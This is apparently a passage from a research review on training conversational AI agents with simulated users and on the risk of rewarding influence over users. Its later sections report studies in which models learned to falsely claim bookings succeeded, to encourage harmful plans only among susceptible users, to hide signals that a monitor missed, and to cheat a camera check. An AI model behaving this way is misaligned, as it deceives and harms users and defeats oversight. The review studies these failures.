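A policy can also learn habits that work only on one simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which calls this "user-simulator hacking", trained agents with the same simulated user at two levels of randomness. With the nearly deterministic user, the training reward rose faster and further, but the agent became worse at the tasks. The agent trained with the more varied user kept its performance.

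Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, looked for the same problem by swapping simulators after training. One simulator was a Qwen model prompted to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat. The table shows the scores, out of 100, that language models gave the resulting conversations.

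| Assistant | Tested with the prompted simulator | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the prompted simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants scored about the same when tested with the prompted simulator, but almost ten points apart when tested with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator still gained 12 points when tested with the fine-tuned one, so some of what it learned carried over, but the 20-point gain measured with the prompted simulator overstated its improvement.

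### Putting people in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of simulated users with real people. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and 31 simulators then played the customer in the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, at rates of up to 77.8%.

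The transcripts suggest why. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers together, while a person might write only that she needs help with a return. The researchers tested a prompt based on these findings with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the simulated success rates matched the human ones less well.

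Phan and colleagues report an even larger gap. In their test, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when three leading models played the user, and they give its success rate with people as 63.6%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues obtained that same figure with GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from their study, part of the gap may reflect GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

An average can also hide errors in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks that GPT-4o had solved between zero and five times in five simulated attempts. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved in simulation and 39.0% of the time on those it had solved three times out of five. Some of this difference is regression to the mean. In only five attempts, an agent will fail every time on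 some tasks that it can occasionally solve, and it would do better on them in a second round with the same simulator.

The mismatch was larger for some groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Training only on simulated users may therefore prepare an assistant least well for people it already serves badly. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant.

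Participants in both studies were acting out an assigned task. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead used 3,866 real conversations between customers and merchants' service agents on a mobile app. Customers left contact details in 51.2% of these conversations, but when general-purpose models played the same customers, the share ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%. Simulators can thus be too reluctant as well as too agreeable, and an assistant trained with a reluctant one might learn to push harder than real customers need.

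Simulated users who write like people don't necessarily produce realistic outcomes. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) ranked several simulation methods by how closely their messages resembled people's, and again by how well the agent's successes and failures matched those in 483 human conversations. The two rankings differed. A simulated customer can write convincingly but abandon the goal halfway through, or never trigger the mistakes that agents make with people.

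### Training a model to be the user

One remedy is to train the simulator on real users' messages. Naous, Laban and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write each user message, given the conversation so far and a one-line summary of the user's aim. It also learned to produce an end-of-conversation marker after the assistant's last reply. Starting from a model with no assistant training worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant. UserLM-8b scored 63.5 at ending conversations where real users had.

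Naous, Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, solved 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not compare either figure with results from people. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the task information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and was far more likely to add demands that were not in the task (43.8% against 1.1%), such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Some of the drop therefore comes from UserLM-8b straying from the task.

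Gul and colleagues address this weakness in UserLM-2.0, published in October 2026. They fine-tune a model on real conversations and then apply GRPO to the simulator itself, with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,\big(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}\big).$$

The quality term is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats a message or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task that the simulated user conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a *discriminator*, a small model trained to tell real from simulated users, classifies the messages as real, and 0 otherwise. Ending the conversation adds 0.2 if the user has conveyed everything and subtracts 0.2 if not. A natural conversation that conveys four of five details and stops too early scores $0.8 + 1 - 0.2 = 1.6$. One that conveys all five in obviously artificial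 prose and stops scores $1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2$.

The simulator can exploit its reward just as an assistant can. When the discriminator was kept fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing fewer, much longer messages. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. They count a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly, passes the quality check and fools at least one of three detectors.

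| User | Task conveyed | Fooled at least one detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

Reinforcement learning mainly improved UserLM-2.0's ability to keep to the task. A detector trained specifically to recognise it gave its messages an average 9% probability of being human, down from 25% before reinforcement learning, compared with 96% for real users' messages. UserLM-2.0 also still has difficulty with long requests, and only 12.6% of its conversations were valid when a task had seven parts. The paper doesn't train an assistant with UserLM-2.0, so the value of these gains for training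 is still unknown.

Phan and colleagues train agents with their simulator, MIMESIS. They first trained it on human conversations, then on a dataset in which users explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for 13 kinds of behaviour seen in real users, such as judging by unstated criteria, gradually changing their demands and failing to answer a clarifying question. On RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with human ones, the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS scored 94.0, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

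Agents trained with MIMESIS outscored those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators, by margins ranging from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents therefore probably didn't just learn MIMESIS's quirks. But the test didn't include people, and simulators may share faults that people don't have.

A third approach also uses the simulator as a source of rewards. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a private assessment before each user message. The assessment includes the user's thoughts, a reaction, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions. This can reveal judgements that the message itself leaves out, since a user who realises that an answer is wrong may just rephrase the request. Assistants trained on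 these ratings did about as well as those trained with a separate judge model, with less than half the computation.

The simulators' ratings are a rough guide. On held-out conversations, the largest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.42 for an untrained model of the same size. WildChat users never gave ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the reference ratings from the transcripts. In a separate test on conversations that real users had rated, the trained simulators again did better than prompted ones of the same size. Using one model as both user and judge saves computation, but a flaw in the simulator then affects both the conversation and its score.

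### Whether people prefer the resulting assistant

Suh and colleagues tested whether a more realistic simulator produces an assistant that people like better. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with the same algorithm and judges, changing only the simulator. Then 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least five turns. In each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it.

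| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the prompted simulator, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the prompted one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the prompted simulator brought no detectable benefit to people, despite the 20-point gain in simulation. Training with the fine-tuned simulator did benefit them, though modestly. Participants often described the resulting assistant as more personal and more attentive to context, but some found it too wordy.

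The people in this study encountered only the simplest prompted simulator. On WildBench, a set of real user requests for which language models score the responses, the assistant trained with that simulator beat the original assistant in 55.4% of comparisons. Adding real opening messages and a range of personalities to the simulator raised the figure to 61.3%, and fine-tuning the simulator raised it to 68.4%. WildBench comes from the same collection of chats as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator. Larger prompted simulators brought no significant improvement, but enlarging the fine-tuned one from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75.0%.

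It is also unclear whether realism made the difference. Besides being more realistic, the fine-tuned simulator is more varied and more difficult, and in *LOGIGEN* extra randomness alone helped. Training with an equally varied but less humanlike simulator would separate the two explanations. The study does not show that prompted simulators are always inadequate either. CollabLLM learned from a prompted simulator and still raised satisfaction in its user study, perhaps because its reward depended partly on task success, which made the simulator's manner less important.

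The study measured which reply people preferred while writing, not whether the assistant uncovered information they had left out. On WildBench, the advantage over the assistant trained with the prompted simulator was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or programming. A request that omits a traveller's arrival time falls somewhere between these cases, because the task has a definite answer but only the traveller can supply part of it.

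### Learning from real conversations instead

A developer could avoid simulation by training on logged conversations, but logs record only how users responded to the old model's replies. Suppose the old model asked a question in 2% of its replies, and the developer wants to know how users respond to a policy that asks one in each of its first two turns. If the old model's questions were independent of each other, about four in 10,000 conversations would show this. The developer would have only those four to estimate from, and the old model may have asked questions in them because the requests were unusual.

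Real feedback also arrives late. The traveller may reply the next day, and she finds out only on Friday whether the train suited her. By then the policy may have changed. Logs also become outdated. The WildChat data used by Suh and colleagues ends in May 2024 and contains only conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test whether this mattered, they built another simulator from later conversations with different models. The assistant trained on the older data still scored highest with it, at 82.8, compared with 76.8 for the runner-up.

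Privacy limits the user data that developers can collect and use. Gul and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on users' messages may reproduce private information from them. Suh and colleagues restricted their study to assigned writing topics partly because open-ended requests, such as help with a personal email, would have exposed participants' personal details.

Most messages in the logs also contain little explicit feedback. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues had Gemini label 238,636 user reactions in WildChat, and it classed 84.6% as neutral, 14.2% as criticism and 1.3% as praise. A neutral message may come from a satisfied user or from one who has stopped expecting a better answer. Explicit verdicts can be unreliable too. Participants in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. The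 check may have been too strict, but participants couldn't inspect the database, so they may have believed an agent that had made the wrong change.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few further turns. A short continuation gives the simulator less room to distort the conversation, but it also misses benefits that appear only in later turns, as CollabLLM's look-ahead window does when it is too short.

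## The risk of rewarding influence over the user

Rewarding a whole conversation reinforces useful questions, but it also reinforces any other early message that raises the final score, including messages that do so by changing the user. If the score depends on whether users approve of the result, a policy can raise it by giving them what they want or by changing what they want, believe or say. The main argument for keeping the horizon short is that a single-turn episode ends before such a change can raise the score.

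When a request is underspecified, the model can steer the user towards the reading that is easiest to satisfy. Suppose again that the traveller writes "Book it for next Friday" and means the 18th with probability 0.6 and the 11th with probability 0.4. This time the trains on the 11th are nearly full, so the model finds her a suitable one only 50% of the time, compared with 95% on the 18th. It could ask neutrally, "The 11th or the 18th?", or it could write, "The 18th is a much better day to travel. Shall I book that?" Suppose the second message persuades half of the travellers who need the 11th to take the 18th instead, and that they approve of the ticket they get.

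| First move | Reward for final approval | Reward for a suitable train on the date she needed |
|---|---|---|
| Books the 18th without asking | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Asks neutrally | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Asks the leading question | 0.86 | 0.67 |

More generally, if a share $f$ of the travellers who need the 11th give in to the leading question, its reward is $0.77 + 0.18f$ when based on approval but $0.77 - 0.2f$ when based on the date each traveller needed. Persuading any of them therefore raises the first reward and lowers the second.

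However, some influence helps the user. If the model truthfully tells a traveller with flexible plans that the 11th is nearly sold out, she may be glad to switch. The final booking and her approval would look the same in both cases.

### When the system can change what the user wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's state of mind to the usual decision process. They write it $\theta$, and it covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a_t$ affects both the outside world $s$ and the person:

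$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the developer has to choose which version of the person judges each step. Over $H$ steps, three of the options are:

- **Real-time reward**, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$: the person judges each step as they are at that moment.
- **Final reward**, $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$: the person at the end judges everything.
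- **Initial reward**, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$: the person at the start judges everything.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores $-100$ but turns him into a believer, who scores every further one at $+100$. Under real-time reward, the total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so converting him is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps. Under final reward, converting him is best even with a horizon of one, because only the converted Bob's preferences count. Initial reward removes the incentive to convert Bob if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the best policy restores his belief whenever he begins to doubt.

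Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every possible version of the person. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which version should count. The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones.

They also consider a simple case in which the system can change the person once and irreversibly. They prove that if the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best achievable without it, real-time reward makes the change optimal once the horizon is long enough. But a short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click and loses the user's trust only later, so it is optimal at a horizon of one but not at longer ones.

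Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious kind of rule allows a policy only if every possible version of the person prefers that policy to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. It would also forbid steering the traveller to the 18th if the ticket cost her money and was useless for her original plans.

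### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from approval by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' ratings of its replies. Each round of training made replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely, and the next round used new conversations. The four settings were personal problems, bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

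Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings. In the booking setting, the software returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, but Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible in the setting about personal problems. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer who looks only at averages could easily miss the problem.

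Mixing in safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It also improved scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to see. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead. The second model was worse at catching this.

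These experiments show the danger of rewarding approval more clearly than the danger of long horizons. Conversations lasted two turns in the booking and advice settings and one in the others. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test on Meta's chatbot. Training rewarded replies for being helpful, safe and likely to receive a heart from the user. The version with the strongest heart reward received 28% more hearts than the baseline. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, because users often give a heart to a friendly farewell. It ended about half as many replies with a question. Most of the missing questions may have been offers of further help, but the model's repeated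 goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear, which is when a clarifying question would have been most useful.

The best-known deployed case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automatic tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

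This is only indirect evidence about long horizons, because OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as rating a response to a prompt, and several things changed at once. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published earlier the same week, also attributes the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and states that the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might work as it does for clickbait, where the harm shows up later. But a system can also influence long-term satisfaction, as Bob's case shows.

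Real users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average. The study is observational and measures potential rather than actual harm, but a reward based on such ratings would favour these conversations.

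### Evidence on longer horizons

Recent studies come close to testing whether multi-turn training makes manipulation worse, but they don't isolate the effect of training over more turns. *CogManip* (2026) instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as steering the user towards one option or making the user more dependent. The model shifted towards emotional pressure, but its goals didn't come from training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference training can make a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. The prompt can be a whole dialogue, but the reward scores only one reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model that its developers optimised for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one version, the reward model preferred the new replies 70.7% of the time while real engagement fell. This shows overfitting to the reward model,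 but not that the chat model manipulated anyone.

An experiment with multi-turn RL comes from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. A model plays a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house, and another model plays the buyer. The researchers know the true features of the house, $\phi$, and estimate the buyer's beliefs about them before the conversation, $b_0$, and after the seller's $n$ messages, $b_n$. Their measure of deception is

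$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\|\phi - b_n\|_1 - \|\phi - b_0\|_1\Big),$$

which is positive if the buyer ends up further from the truth. Of the five measures they compared, this one agreed best with human ratings. The table gives it on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Success at the task | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained for task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
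| Trained for task success and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained for low deception only, with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The training in the third row rewarded persuasion over a whole conversation but didn't make the seller more persuasive, so we can't infer from it whether successful training would make the seller less honest. In the last row, a reward for the whole conversation cut deception by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model, because the reward depended on facts the seller couldn't change.

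### Scoring against a goal fixed in advance

The same reasoning supports a common reply to the argument for short horizons, which is that a long horizon is much less dangerous when persuading the user can't increase the reward. In most of the training described in earlier sections, the simulated user has a fixed goal $g$, and a program checks the result against it. If the instructions specify the 11th, the policy earns nothing by persuading the simulated traveller to accept the 18th. Checking the airline's or railway's records would likewise give no reward to a model that lied about a booking or talked the user out of one. The policy can still exploit quirks of the simulator, however.

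This protection covers only what the check measures. If the check covers the traveller's arrival time and budget but not her need for a flexible ticket, the model can still steer her towards a non-refundable ticket because it is easier to find. Several methods also add softer rewards, such as CollabLLM's rating for engagement or FACA's credit for the user's reactions, and a model can raise these by influencing the user.

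A correct result doesn't show that the model asked good questions either. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested one agent with seven models playing the user. In successful conversations where the simulated user volunteered too much, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions on average and earned the same reward.

Finally, many people don't have a settled goal at the start. Suppose the traveller would happily move to the 18th if she knew it would save her 40 euros. If the model mentions the saving and she switches, the conversation earns 0 when scored against her original date. Training would therefore teach the model not to mention the cheaper date. This is the weakness of initial reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison.

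### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that doesn't need a fixed goal. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each action $a$ in situation $s$, an overseer forecasts how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The policy then maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the forecast. Later rewards don't count towards the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, which ordinary reinforcement learning creates.

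MONA resembles the one-step updates with long-run values described earlier, except that those methods estimate the value from how conversations turn out. With those methods, a trick that improves the outcome raises the value even if nobody understands the trick. In MONA, the overseer has to understand for itself why the action would help.

In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor failed to detect the signal. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this. But the hidden signals came back when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result that a frozen model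 reached from the summary. CollabLLM's look-ahead also scores a reply by simulating what follows, so it wouldn't provide MONA's protection.

A forecast could also reward good questions. In the example of the two Fridays, an overseer who knew how full the trains were could value the neutral question at 0.77, the leading one at 0.67 and an immediate booking at 0.57 without seeing the traveller's answer. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test clarifying questions, but SpeakRL's gains offer some support for the idea, since its judge also graded questions without seeing their consequences.

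Much then depends on the overseer's judgment. MONA targets multi-step plans, such as making an innocent remark so that a later suggestion is more persuasive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent sycophancy within a single message. The leading question is a single message, so an overseer that mistook it for helpful advice would reward it. An overseer may also undervalue good questions, as annotators are thought to do, and would give no credit for a question whose benefit it couldn't foresee. Because of such losses in performance, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

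Automating the overseer may add to the loss. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a toy world from the original paper, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs through the task. With MONA and perfect forecasts, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With forecasts from a trained model, the best agent didn't cheat either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so too little training may explain the failure, rather than poor forecasts.
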